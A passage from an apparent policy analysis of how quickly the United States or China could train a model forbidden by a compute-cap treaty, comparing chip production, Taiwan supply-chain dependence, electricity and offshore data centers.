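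That is half the estimated compute of GPT-4 and ten times the limit on new training runs in the MIRI draft. If Meituan's account is right, a Chinese company has already used Chinese-designed chips to train a model that the draft would forbid. But 910Bs may contain TSMC silicon and foreign memory, so this doesn't prove that China could make all the parts itself. LongCat also performs well below the leading models.

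Meituan did not disclose how efficiently it used the chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume that training was making progress 40 to 75 percent of the time, and that during that time the chips reached 30 percent of their rated speed, a rate Huawei reported for a smaller run. Multiplying the two gives 12 to 23 percent for *u* in the breakout formula, compared with the 40 percent used in most of the examples so far.

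Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that one Nvidia GB300 does the training work of eight to ten Huawei chips, although its raw speed is only about five times that of a 950DT. For running finished models, a GB300 is worth only about three Huawei chips. DeepSeek's founder told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, which Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate would be enough to serve its customers and do much of its post-training. Having these chips isn't evidence that DeepSeek pre-trained its V4 model on them, and the company still seems to reserve Nvidia chips for its most important runs.

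Tech Buzz China and Cunningham also considered a stronger Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which they think took around 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A cluster of 50,000 950DTs could do that run in about 49 days, or 33 to 146 days depending on failures and efficiency. A million of these chips would take about 100 days to do a run of 10^27 FLOP, on the generous assumption that performance held up at that scale. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 320,000 950DTs in 2026. The final run may also use a fifth or less of a project's total compute, because the developer has to test designs and data first.

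### Huawei's large linked systems

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips with fast connections, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. CGTN (2025) reported more than 300 such systems in use at over 20 customers in September 2025. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported more than 1,000 systems built from 910Cs a year later. If all of them are full size, they hold at least 384,000 chips, or about 290,000 H100e, spread across many owners.

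Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is supposed to link 8,192 chips, but the machine Huawei exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 (董, 2026, *华为全联接大会*). Any chip in an Nvidia rack can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei can't provide this for thousands of chips, so it arranges them in layers: 64 to a rack, 16 racks to a pod and eight pods to the full system. Data traveling between distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested. How well such a system trains models depends on how much of the heavy traffic the software can keep between neighboring chips. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge this.

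Production also limits these systems. According to Converge Digest, Huawei's 2025 plans include an even larger SuperCluster rated at 524 × 10^18 FLOP per second at 8-bit precision, or about 265,000 H100e. It would need more than 500,000 Ascend 950s, about half of those Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### Are Western estimates too low?

Some past forecasts of China's AI chip production appear to have been too low. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. In December, McGuire used a "very aggressive" assumption of 800,000 for Huawei alone, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about 800,000.

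Huawei also now plans to release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than previously planned, 董 reports. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), in the state newspaper *Global Times*, presents this as part of a wider pattern that includes CXMT's mass production of a new generation of memory. Huawei may also have hidden capacity. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust* (2026) relays claims, which Huawei denies, that the company controls at least 11 chip factories through state-owned fronts, including memory plants run with a company named SwaySure.

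The main reply is that Huawei beat the 2025 forecasts largely with foreign parts, which it can't count on getting again. In *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (罗, 2026), Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, admits that supply falls far short of Chinese demand, and another Huawei executive says that China's advanced factories can't meet the needs of both phones and AI chips. The same article cites a Reuters report that price quotes for the 950DT had risen by 20 to 50 percent in two months, mainly because of the cost of HBM. Huawei has also put off the global launch of its AI chips, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

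The rising price of HBM is better evidence than the chip shortage, because it supports Epoch AI's view that HBM is the bottleneck. The shortage doesn't show how many chips Huawei makes, since demand could exceed supply at either 1.5 million or 3 million chips. In late November 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) still found no Chinese company making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping chips with HBM and would not name the source. Either Epoch AI's figure for Chinese HBM is too high, or someone is making or smuggling more HBM than outsiders can see.

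An error of this kind would hardly affect the comparison with Nvidia, since Huawei's output would still be under 8 percent of Nvidia's even if it were double the estimate. It matters more for a treaty, because the forecasters missed a stockpile of parts bought in advance, which is what a country planning a breakout would rely on.

### What would remain under a cap

How much the factories add depends on how many chips China already has. The table below applies the breakout formula to a run of 10^27 FLOP at 20 percent of rated speed. It assumes that the factories are running when the breakout begins and that China can connect new chips immediately, and it leaves out mobilization time.

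| Chips at the start | No new chips | Only chips with Chinese HBM | All of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 19 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 500,000 H100e | 3.8 months | 3.7 months | 3.1 months |

Under a run limit, China would keep its current stock, which is larger than either of these, and new production would make little difference to a run of this size. But if a strict stock limit held China to 100,000 H100e and did not restrict its factories or their foreign memory, new production could cut the training time by two-thirds.

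A production halt would remove most of this reserve, because new memory wafers would take five months to become finished chips, on top of the time needed to restart the factories. Existing parts are the exception. If China hid as much HBM as Huawei is thought to have obtained in 2024, along with enough processors, it could package about a million 910Cs, or around 790,000 H100e. That is nearly eleven months of output at the 2026 rate. Chinese firms built up the original stockpile in the months before controls they expected, and a halt announced long in advance would give both countries the same incentive to stockpile.

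A ban that covered only HBM would leave a larger gap. Huawei could keep making 950PRs, which account for over two-fifths of its computing power in 2026. Their memory is half as fast as the 910C's, but Huawei designed them for arithmetic-heavy work, so they might be useful for training too. CXMT's ordinary memory lines would also stay open. HBM takes up less than 9 percent of CXMT's memory wafers in 2026, so after a breakout the company could switch many more to HBM, as fast as it could get the equipment to stack them. SMIC could likewise switch the advanced lines that now make phone processors to AI chips.

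## How far does American capacity depend on factories in Taiwan?

The United States gets more and better chips than China does, but from factories that are mostly in Taiwan. China's chip factories produce far less than Nvidia's suppliers, but Beijing can direct them because they are in China. American dependence on Taiwan hardly matters for a breakout lasting weeks or months, because the chips for it are already in American data centers. A breakout that takes years, or one that starts from a low limit on chip stocks, needs new chips, and the United States can't yet make many of those alone.

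### From design to server

Nvidia designs its processors in California, and TSMC makes them, mostly in Taiwan. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips (chips that calculate rather than store data) at about 90 percent. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that in 2022 Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity to make these chips and the United States had none. The two figures for Taiwan may differ only because the sources define "most advanced" differently.

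High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes mostly from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung. The third large maker, Micron, is American, but as of 2025 it made its HBM mainly in Taiwan and Japan. TSMC packages the processor and memory together by mounting them side by side on a thin slice of silicon with dense wiring. PolicyRisk's *Taiwan*, a listing that cites no sources, puts the island's share of this kind of packaging at 88 percent.

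Taiwanese companies also build many of the servers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 Taiwanese suppliers. AMD's competing system also depends on Taiwanese companies, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first chip, so switching to another American designer wouldn't remove the dependence on Taiwan. Chmura, a consultancy, finds that 94 percent of US graphics processor imports came from Taiwan as of January 2026.

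TSMC's first Arizona plant began volume production in late 2024, and a year later Nvidia showed the first wafer of Blackwell processors made there. But those wafers had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so a blockade of Taiwan would have cut off the supply of American-made processors too. Amkor, an American packaging company, started building an Arizona plant in 2025 and planned to begin production in 2028. TSMC has also planned two packaging plants in the state.

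Other companies could supply parts of the chain. Intel began production on its newest process in Arizona in 2025, at first for its own processors, and it does advanced packaging in New Mexico. Samsung agreed the same year to make AI chips for Tesla at its plant in Taylor, Texas. Micron expected its new Idaho factory to produce its first memory wafers in 2027 and planned to bring HBM packaging to the United States later. On those schedules, the country could not make an AI chip with HBM entirely domestically before about 2028.

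The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term in January 2029, according to the Stimson Center. Taiwan has called a 40 percent shift of chip capacity impossible. Trump has also spoken of 50 percent of the chip business by 2029, but the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the Arizona plants will make a meaningful difference in time, partly because of labor and water shortages. Ahram Online's *America's Many Chip Vulnerabilities* cites an industry projection that the United States will have almost 30 percent of world capacity for chips below ten nanometers by 2032, though that category includes older generations than the ones AI companies now buy.

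### When a breakout needs new chips

The table below shows how long it would take to train a model with 10^27 FLOP on chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed, excluding mobilization time. Nvidia is expected to produce about 1.9 million H100e a month in 2026. The columns show the training time if the United States receives none, a tenth or all of that output and can connect the chips immediately.

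| Chips at the start | No new chips | A tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output | All of Nvidia's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 293 days | 82 days | 29 days |
| 500,000 H100e | 59 days | 46 days | 24 days |
| 5 million H100e | 6 days | 6 days | 6 days |

Under a run limit, the United States could do this run without Taiwan, because with 5 million H100e, about what Google alone owns, new chips would shorten it by only a few hours. Under a stock limit of 100,000 H100e, new chips from Taiwan could make the run ten times as fast.

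With the same limit of 100,000 H100e, China would need about 12 months using only the chips it can make with Chinese HBM, or six months using all of Huawei's 2026 output. The United States would need almost ten months without new chips. A strict stock limit and a cutoff from Taiwan could therefore put China ahead, even though these figures assume that American chips reach twice the share of their rated speed that Chinese chips do.

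New chips also matter more for larger forbidden runs. A run of 10^29 FLOP would take 5 million H100e about 19 months, and Nvidia's full output would reduce that to less than eight months.

### If Taiwan's factories stopped

A Chinese blockade would stop shipments of finished chips and servers at once. It would also trap unfinished wafers in TSMC's factories and leave few plants able to attach South Korean HBM to processors. The factories might soon run short of power, since Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. In 2026 Chmura was already warning of impending shortages in Taiwan of energy and helium, a gas that chipmakers use for cooling.

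Chips already in American data centers would keep running, and companies could still install those that had left Taiwan. If warehouses and unfinished data centers held three months of Nvidia's 2026 output, which is only a guess, that inventory would come to almost 6 million H100e, about three times China's domestic stock.

After that, American compute would stop growing and slowly shrink as chips failed. Epoch AI measured the world's compute growing 2.6-fold a year. A country that missed one year of growth at that rate would have 38 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had, and one that missed two years would have 15 percent.

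A war could be worse than a blockade because it might destroy the factories and spread to other suppliers. A 2024 Bloomberg Economics analysis, presented in The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, assumes that a war would also cut off South Korean chips, which would remove the main source of HBM. Bloomberg more recently estimated, in Insurance Journal (2026), that a US–Chinese war over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 percent of global output.

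Invezz's *After Hormuz, is Taiwan the next economic shock* (2026) estimates that any country would need at least five years to replace Taiwan's chip factories. That is a rough figure from an investment site, but TSMC's experience makes it plausible. Its first Arizona plant took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production, with help from engineers and suppliers in Taiwan.

Factories outside Taiwan have little spare capacity. CNAS (2026) quotes TSMC's chief executive as saying that the supply of wafers, not electricity, limits the AI build-out. Chipmakers hesitate to expand because new plants are slow and expensive to build and past booms left them with too many.

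But the United States could break out without replacing all of Taiwan's production. As the table shows, a tenth of Nvidia's output would cut a 293-day run to 82 days. Processors made in Arizona could remove much of the dependence long before the United States became self-sufficient, if they had American packaging and a supply of HBM.

### Why China is more exposed overall

Epoch AI published a model in October 2026 that seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its author, Daniel Carey, estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. He used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to trace chips through the economy and model both a shock to Taiwan's supply and a decoupling of supply chains.

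Tables of this kind pick up chips that an industry buys inside other products. Suppose a carmaker spends one cent of every dollar of sales on chips and 20 cents on electronic parts, and the makers of those parts spend 15 percent of their own sales on chips. The carmaker's direct dependence is one cent per dollar, but the parts add another three. Economists extend the sum through every layer of suppliers:

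**total chip content = c + cA + cA² + …**

Here c lists each industry's direct spending on chips per dollar of output, and A is the table of what industries buy from one another. Older tables often grouped chips with computers and other electronics. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* uses OECD data that separate them, which allows a more direct measure.

China's high exposure probably arises because its factories put chips into so many of the world's phones, appliances and cars. That exposure is weak evidence about a breakout, which needs only one kind of chip. Huawei makes AI chips although it currently has no access to TSMC, and the Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering a rule to stop companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign factories for advanced chips. China would still lose some supply in a Taiwan crisis, because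 TSMC also makes H200-class chips, and IFP estimates that current US rules could allow up to a million of those into China.

Economic statistics may also understate the American side. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* explains that GDP misses most of the value Nvidia adds because the company outsources its manufacturing. An exposure measure based on the same accounts could have the same error.

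The 2.7 figure is more useful for judging whether China would cause a disruption at all. In Bloomberg's 2026 war scenario, reported in Insurance Journal, China loses 11 percent of its GDP in the first year and the United States loses 6.6 percent. China could therefore do more damage to American AI chip supply than to its own, but in that scenario it would lose a larger share of its GDP than the United States would.

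### Allied control under a cap

If the United States broke a cap, it would need foreign consent to get most of its new chips. Taiwan could stop exporting processors and packaged chips, and South Korea could stop exporting high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Either refusal would start to reduce American supply within weeks or months. Japan supplies many of the chemicals and machines that chip factories use, and the Dutch company ASML supplies lithography machines. A refusal to sell new machines would take effect more slowly because factories could keep using the ones they have, though they would still need spare parts and service.

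These governments might not refuse. Japan and South Korea are US military allies, and American companies make some of the machines that TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix need. Taiwan relies on American arms, and its chip supply gives Washington a reason to defend it, an idea known as the silicon shield. If Taiwan cut off the United States, Washington would have less reason to defend it. Chinese negotiators would have little reason to count on a refusal unless the agreement required one.

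If the supplier governments joined the agreement, it could require them to stop shipments to whichever country broke out. Under a low stock limit, that cutoff could slow an American breakout by many months. Including Taiwan would be hard because Beijing claims the island and would probably not sign a treaty alongside its government. In May 2026, Xi Jinping told Trump that Taiwan was the most important issue between their countries.

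A production halt would run into the same problem. Washington would need Taiwan and South Korea to close their factories, and to restart production after a breakout. Beijing could reopen SMIC and CXMT on its own authority. Each packaging or memory plant that opens in the United States would narrow this difference, so China might object to new American plants even if they made only permitted chips.

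China could also threaten the supply directly. A blockade could start a war and would do little against a breakout that finished in weeks. Restricting materials would be less dangerous. Ruberry (2026) writes in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials US chipmakers buy comes from China, and that China has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make chips. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) considers American self-sufficiency unrealistic but argues that mineral reserves, backup suppliers that chipmakers approve in advance and a few well-chosen plants could greatly reduce China's leverage.

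The United States has begun to organize its suppliers, though for general economic security rather than a breakout. On November 15, 2026, it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure, enforce their national rules more strictly and reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers. They also proposed five working groups, including ones on supply chains and security.

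Taiwan and the Netherlands have not signed the declaration. Taiwan does take part in Pax Silica, the wider American-led group behind it, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Asia Times reported that the Netherlands attended the group's first summit in December 2025 but did not sign its founding declaration. The EU signed in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

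The reported terms do not oblige Japan or South Korea to keep supplying the United States if it abandons a compute cap. Bean notes that critics already fault the wider group for being non-binding. The proposed fund is also modest, at $250 million, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it the government had committed. By comparison, TSMC's planned investment in Arizona had reached $165 billion by 2025.

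*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the declaration's signatories an exclusive "small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. Negotiators who shared that view would probably count Japanese and South Korean factories toward American breakout capacity, even if those governments said they would refuse to help.

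## Which country could supply the electricity?

Chips from any of these factories need electricity, and China has far more of it than the United States. China used 10,368 terawatt-hours (TWh; one TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026), while American power plants generated about 4,400 TWh. Egan (2025) warns in *Global Compute and National Security* that permits and energy supply could hold back American data centers while countries with energy to spare build quickly. If so, China's power might make up for its weaker chips. But electricity limits a breakout only if the chips aren't already connected to a power supply.

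Chips already in data centers have an electricity supply. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers, mostly in the United States, with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts (GW), including cooling. Such sites draw on average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. If a government stopped other work to train a forbidden model, the sites would use more electricity, but within their existing capacity.

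A country needs new power connections if it moves chips to a larger site, takes them out of storage or makes more. For example, the 600,000 Nvidia H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong would need around 840 megawatts (MW). Some of these chips might fit into existing buildings, since companies fill only about 76 percent of the server racks in the district around Huawei's Horinger campus, according to Epoch AI.

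### Power needed per H100e

China's Horinger site has run about 81,000 H100e on 170 MW since August 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that SpaceX's site in Tennessee has run 1.11 million H100e on 946 MW since June. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed 946 MW in November. Horinger uses 2.1 kilowatts (kW) per H100e and Colossus 2 uses 0.85 kW, so Horinger needs about two and a half times as much power for the same rated compute.

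These figures cover only the computing equipment. To include cooling and other overhead, Epoch AI usually multiplies them by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. The table uses 1.4 for both sites.

| One million H100e | At Horinger's rate, in China | At Colossus 2's rate, in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment only | 2.1 GW | 0.85 GW |
| With cooling and overhead | 2.9 GW | 1.2 GW |
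| Share of national electricity over a year | 0.25% | 0.24% |
| Share of generating capacity added in 2025 | 0.5% | 2.2% |

China has a larger electricity supply than the United States, but its chips are less efficient by about the same factor, so running a million H100e would take almost the same share of each country's supply.

The ratio between the sites is probably more reliable than the size of either. Epoch AI inferred Horinger's chip count from its cooling equipment, so if the campus is larger or smaller than it looks, the chips and the power change together. The power draw of a Huawei server matters more.

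The gap between Chinese and American data centers in power needed per H100e may widen. Epoch AI projects that a Horinger building due to open in 2028, full of Ascend 950s, will add about 37,000 H100e and 135 MW, or 3.6 kW per H100e. The next expansion of Colossus 2 should need only 0.82 kW per H100e. If Chinese chips reach 20 percent of their rated speed in training and American chips reach 40 percent, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 4.1 TWh at Horinger's rate and 0.84 TWh at Colossus 2's. The Chinese run would need about five times as much electricity, but China as a whole uses 4.1 TWh in three and a half hours.

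### Generation and spare capacity

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). The United States added 53 GW, its most since 2002, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

The difference between the two countries is shrinking. The China Electricity Council, an industry body, counted 250 GW of new generating capacity in the first nine months of 2026. It expects more than 350 GW for the year, according to the 每日经济新闻 news report *中电联：预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过3.5亿千瓦* (2026). American developers planned 86 GW.

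| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Total generating capacity | 4,160 GW (October 2026) | about 1,300 GW (end of 2025) |
| Record peak demand | 1,560 GW (August 2026) | about 760 GW (July 2025) |
| Added in 2025 | 543 GW | 53 GW |
| Expected or planned for 2026 | more than 350 GW | 86 GW |

Capacity is the most that a plant can produce, and solar panels and wind turbines rarely produce that much. Solar and wind made up 434 GW of the capacity China added in 2025. Of the 86 GW planned in the United States, 55 GW is solar and wind, and 6.3 GW is gas. Another 24 GW is batteries, which store power but don't generate it.

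The Chinese total in the table comes from 第一财经's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026), which reports official statistics. Without wind and solar, the total is about 2,120 GW. The record peak demand comes from 国家能源局's *8月份全社会用电量再破万亿，负荷创历史新高* (2026), a notice by China's National Energy Administration. The difference between the capacity without wind and solar and the record peak is 560 GW. This is an upper bound on spare capacity at peak demand, because some plants are always under repair, dams can run low, and grid operators have to keep a reserve.

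Liu Mingyang, of the power department of China's energy administration, warned in August 2026 that some regions could run short of electricity on hot days without wind or in the evening after solar output stops. *“十五五”电网投资将达5万亿以上，中电联详解推进算电协同* (祝, 2026) reports a forecast that conventional plants would add about 100 GW in 2026, roughly the same as the growth in peak demand. On that forecast, spare capacity when supply is tightest would barely grow.

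China could supply the electricity more easily in most hours. Its coal plants generated 4.0 percent less electricity in July 2026 than a year earlier, and 4.6 percent less in August, according to the energy administration, so many could burn more coal if a breakout required it. A million H100e would need only 2.9 GW. Chinese data centers of all kinds used about 1.6 percent of the country's electricity in 2025. *广东算力半年用电猛增21%，全国算力耗电年均新增将超千亿度* (林, 2026) quotes another official as saying that they have little effect on the national balance.

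The United States also has spare generating capacity outside peak hours. Its power plants generate about 500 GW on average, while record demand is 760 GW. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the grid could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut their consumption by the equivalent of a full shutdown for about 22 hours a year, or 0.25 percent of the time. At Colossus 2's power use per H100e, 76 GW would power more than 60 million H100e. The estimate does not include local limits on power lines, which are the main obstacle for a large data center.

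### Waiting for a connection

In 2024, Dominion, the utility serving northern Virginia's huge cluster of data centers, said that large new sites there might wait up to seven years to connect to the grid. American power plants that began operating in 2023 had typically requested a connection about five years earlier. Waits vary widely by region, and neither country seems to publish an official average for large users.

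Chinese examples suggest a shorter wait, though not an immediate connection. In Shaoguan, a data center hub in Guangdong province, the grid company began planning with local officials in 2022. By June 2026 it had opened at least three substations, which can supply up to about 840 MW, enough for roughly 290,000 H100e at Horinger's rate. China can also send more than 340 GW from its western provinces to the east over long-distance lines, and local governments have approved 12 projects to connect computing sites directly to clean power plants, Xinhua reports.

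But of the two sites compared above, the American one grew much faster, despite China's large power surplus. Workers began clearing land at Colossus 2 in February 2025, next to an existing building. The site had 239 MW of computing equipment running within eight months and 946 MW within sixteen. Horinger took 20 months from land clearing to its first 42 MW and 34 months to reach 170 MW. Huawei's limited chip supply may explain much of the delay.

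### How American companies get around the grid

Colossus 2 grew quickly because xAI installed gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid. It put them just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts the site's own supply, mostly gas and batteries, at about 1.3 GW. The older Colossus 1, which OODA Loop's *xAI’s Colossus 2* puts at around 300 MW, uses both turbines and a grid connection.

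Other companies have copied the approach, but they compete for the same turbines. Taylor and Reolfi (2026), in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, find that planned gas projects are increasing and that developers rarely cancel them, but a shortage of turbines still limits them. By the end of 2025, GE Vernova, the largest American maker, had sold nearly all the large turbines it could deliver before 2029. Smaller turbines and gas engines are available sooner but cost more per unit of power. To build faster, a government could also take over turbines that other customers had ordered.

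Restarting closed nuclear plants takes longer, and few can be restarted. As of 2025, owners were preparing to reopen three: Palisades in Michigan, Crane in Pennsylvania and Duane Arnold in Iowa. Together they would supply about 2.2 GW, enough for nearly two million H100e, but Duane Arnold was not due back until 2029. Most other closed American reactors have been dismantled too far to restart.

Batteries are easier to get. The United States had almost 52 GW by mid-2026, with 14 GW more planned by the end of the year, according to EIA (2026). Batteries can carry a data center through a few hours of peak demand, which might let a utility connect it before building new plants, but they can't power a training run for months. Lewis (2026), in *EIA*, reports that renewables and storage should add 82.7 GW in the following 12 months while fossil-fuel capacity falls, so round-the-clock power could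 remain scarce even as total capacity grows.

### Can cheap power make up for weaker chips?

Plentiful electricity lets China run inefficient chips, but it does little to make them cheaper or less scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100e to build and equip, compared with about $32,000 for Colossus 2. At an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour, powering one H100e at Horinger would cost about $2,600 a year. Five years of free power would save about $13,000 per H100e, much less than the $47,000 difference in the cost of building and equipping the sites.

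In a breakout, a government might ignore cost, so the amount of electricity available matters more than its price. All the AI chips China is likely to make in 2026, about 1.1 million H100e, would need roughly 3 GW at Horinger's rate, or less than 1 percent of the capacity it expects to add that year. More power would not increase the number of chips. Under Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for 2030, a year's output of chips would need 35 to 53 GW at the same rate. China already plans for growth on that scale. The Electricity Council expects data centers to use 800 TWh in 2030, up from about 170 TWh in 2025, which would raise their average demand by 72 GW.

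The United States is short of electricity largely because it has so many chips. If three-quarters of Nvidia's 2026 output went to American sites, those chips would need about 20 GW at Colossus 2's rate of power use, around three times the gas capacity that developers planned to add to the grid that year. The United States could break out with a small fraction of those chips and still have far more compute than China.

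### When electricity would decide a breakout

Under a run limit, electricity would hardly affect a breakout lasting weeks or months, because both countries could train on chips that are already running. It would be more of a problem for China if it wanted to gather its scattered chips in one place. A million H100e at a single site would need 2.1 GW for computing equipment at Horinger's rate, twice as much as the world's largest AI data center now has. Linking several sites would avoid most of the new construction but slow the training.

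A low stock limit makes power more important, especially for the United States. If the country held 100,000 H100e and then received all of Nvidia's output, about 1.9 million H100e a month, it would need another 2.3 GW every month. No company has connected power that fast at new sites. With a tenth of the output, it would need 0.23 GW a month, about as much as three sites growing at the pace of Colossus 2. Chips from China's factories would add about 0.27 GW of demand a month, slightly more than one new Horinger, but Chinese customers are already receiving chips at about this rate.

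The speed of a breakout would therefore depend heavily on whether the old data centers kept their power equipment. If the stock limit removed chips but left substations, turbines and cooling in place, the sites that Epoch AI tracks could hold up to 17 million H100e, or nine months of Nvidia's output. If the limit also required the parties to dismantle the power equipment, it would slow an American breakout much more than a Chinese one, because the United States could expect to have many more new chips to power.

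If chip production halted, power connections would become free as old chips failed. A country that brought out a hidden stockpile of chips might have to wait for power, but probably for less time than it would take to package and install them.

Electricity could put China ahead in a breakout lasting a year or more, but only if China had enough chips. To finish a run of 10^29 FLOP in one year, the United States would need about 8 million H100e and 9.5 GW, assuming the chips ran at 40 percent of their rated speed. China would need about 16 million H100e and 47 GW, assuming 20 percent. It could plausibly find that much power within a few years, but it has only about a ninth of the chips. If a cap allowed China to hold millions of efficient foreign chips, it too would need about 9.5 GW, and its faster-growing grid could become an advantage.

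## Does compute abroad count in a breakout?

Chinese companies already use large numbers of efficient foreign chips, but many of those chips are outside China. ChinaTalk estimates that offshore compute, meaning chips that a country's companies own or rent abroad, makes up more than a third of the compute Chinese companies can use. A stock limit would have to assign these chips to a country, which is difficult because the country that normally uses them might lose access to them soon after breaking out.

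### How Chinese companies use chips abroad

In the largest projects, a whole cluster serves one Chinese customer. The main example is the Oracle and ByteDance cluster in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, also works with Nvidia through Aolani Cloud, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that ChinaTalk cites. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the firm Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at another site in Johor.

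Chinese cloud companies also run their own data centers abroad. Alibaba now has six in Malaysia, according to ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026). TechNode's *Tencent Cloud plans first Malaysian cloud region in Johor* (2026) reports that Tencent is planning its first cloud region there. Ordinary cloud services don't need AI chips, so the number of data centers is a poor guide to how much AI compute they hold.

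Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies can't freely buy the best chips, because American export controls require a license for any buyer whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever the chips are going. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters of this in May, in guidance that also let "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using chips they already had. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the guidance didn't define the term. Renting chips from a non-Chinese owner avoided the license requirement, and Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) describes renting abroad as a crucial workaround for Chinese AI developers.

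ChinaTalk's estimate of about one million H100e offshore is its least certain because rented chips leave few public records. Some sites, such as INF Tech's, have confirmed chip counts, but for others ChinaTalk relied on tender documents and news reports. It asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. It knows least about neoclouds, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

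Some chips recorded as offshore may be in China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean neocloud, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to a press investigation that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder. That doesn't prove the missing chips went there, but an inspector who relied on import records could easily assign chips to the wrong country.

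### Can rented chips train a large model?

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies probably can't use their offshore compute for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader disagreed, with a stronger argument. Little data has to pass between the chips and the engineers in China during training, so latency would be a serious problem only if a company tried to split one run between Malaysia and China.

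Getting the training data to the site is not a major obstacle either. At four bytes per token, the 35 trillion tokens used to train Meituan's LongCat 2.0 come to 140 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 31 hours. People can also carry data by hand. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented Nvidia servers.

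Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad, which the reader suggested are a bigger barrier, would matter in normal times, but the Chinese government could waive them if it had decided to break out.

The size of each site is a more serious limit. At 40 percent of rated speed, a single rented cluster of 100,000 H100e would take 293 days to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, and the tenant would need access throughout. But the cluster could complete 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit in the MIRI draft, in three days.

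### American data centers abroad

By Epoch AI's count, about 18 percent of the world's AI compute is outside both the United States and China, or about 3.6 million H100e if the world total is 20 million. Even if all of China's offshore compute is in these other countries, at least 2.5 million H100e remain for American companies and everyone else. No public count gives the American companies' share separately.

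Many American sites are in the same places as Chinese ones. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) describes technology giants from both countries spending billions of dollars on data centers in Malaysia. *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* (Lee, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Google are driving the next wave of AI capacity there. American companies sometimes rent compute too. In 2025, Microsoft agreed to rent tens of thousands of Nvidia chips in Europe from Nscale, a British company.

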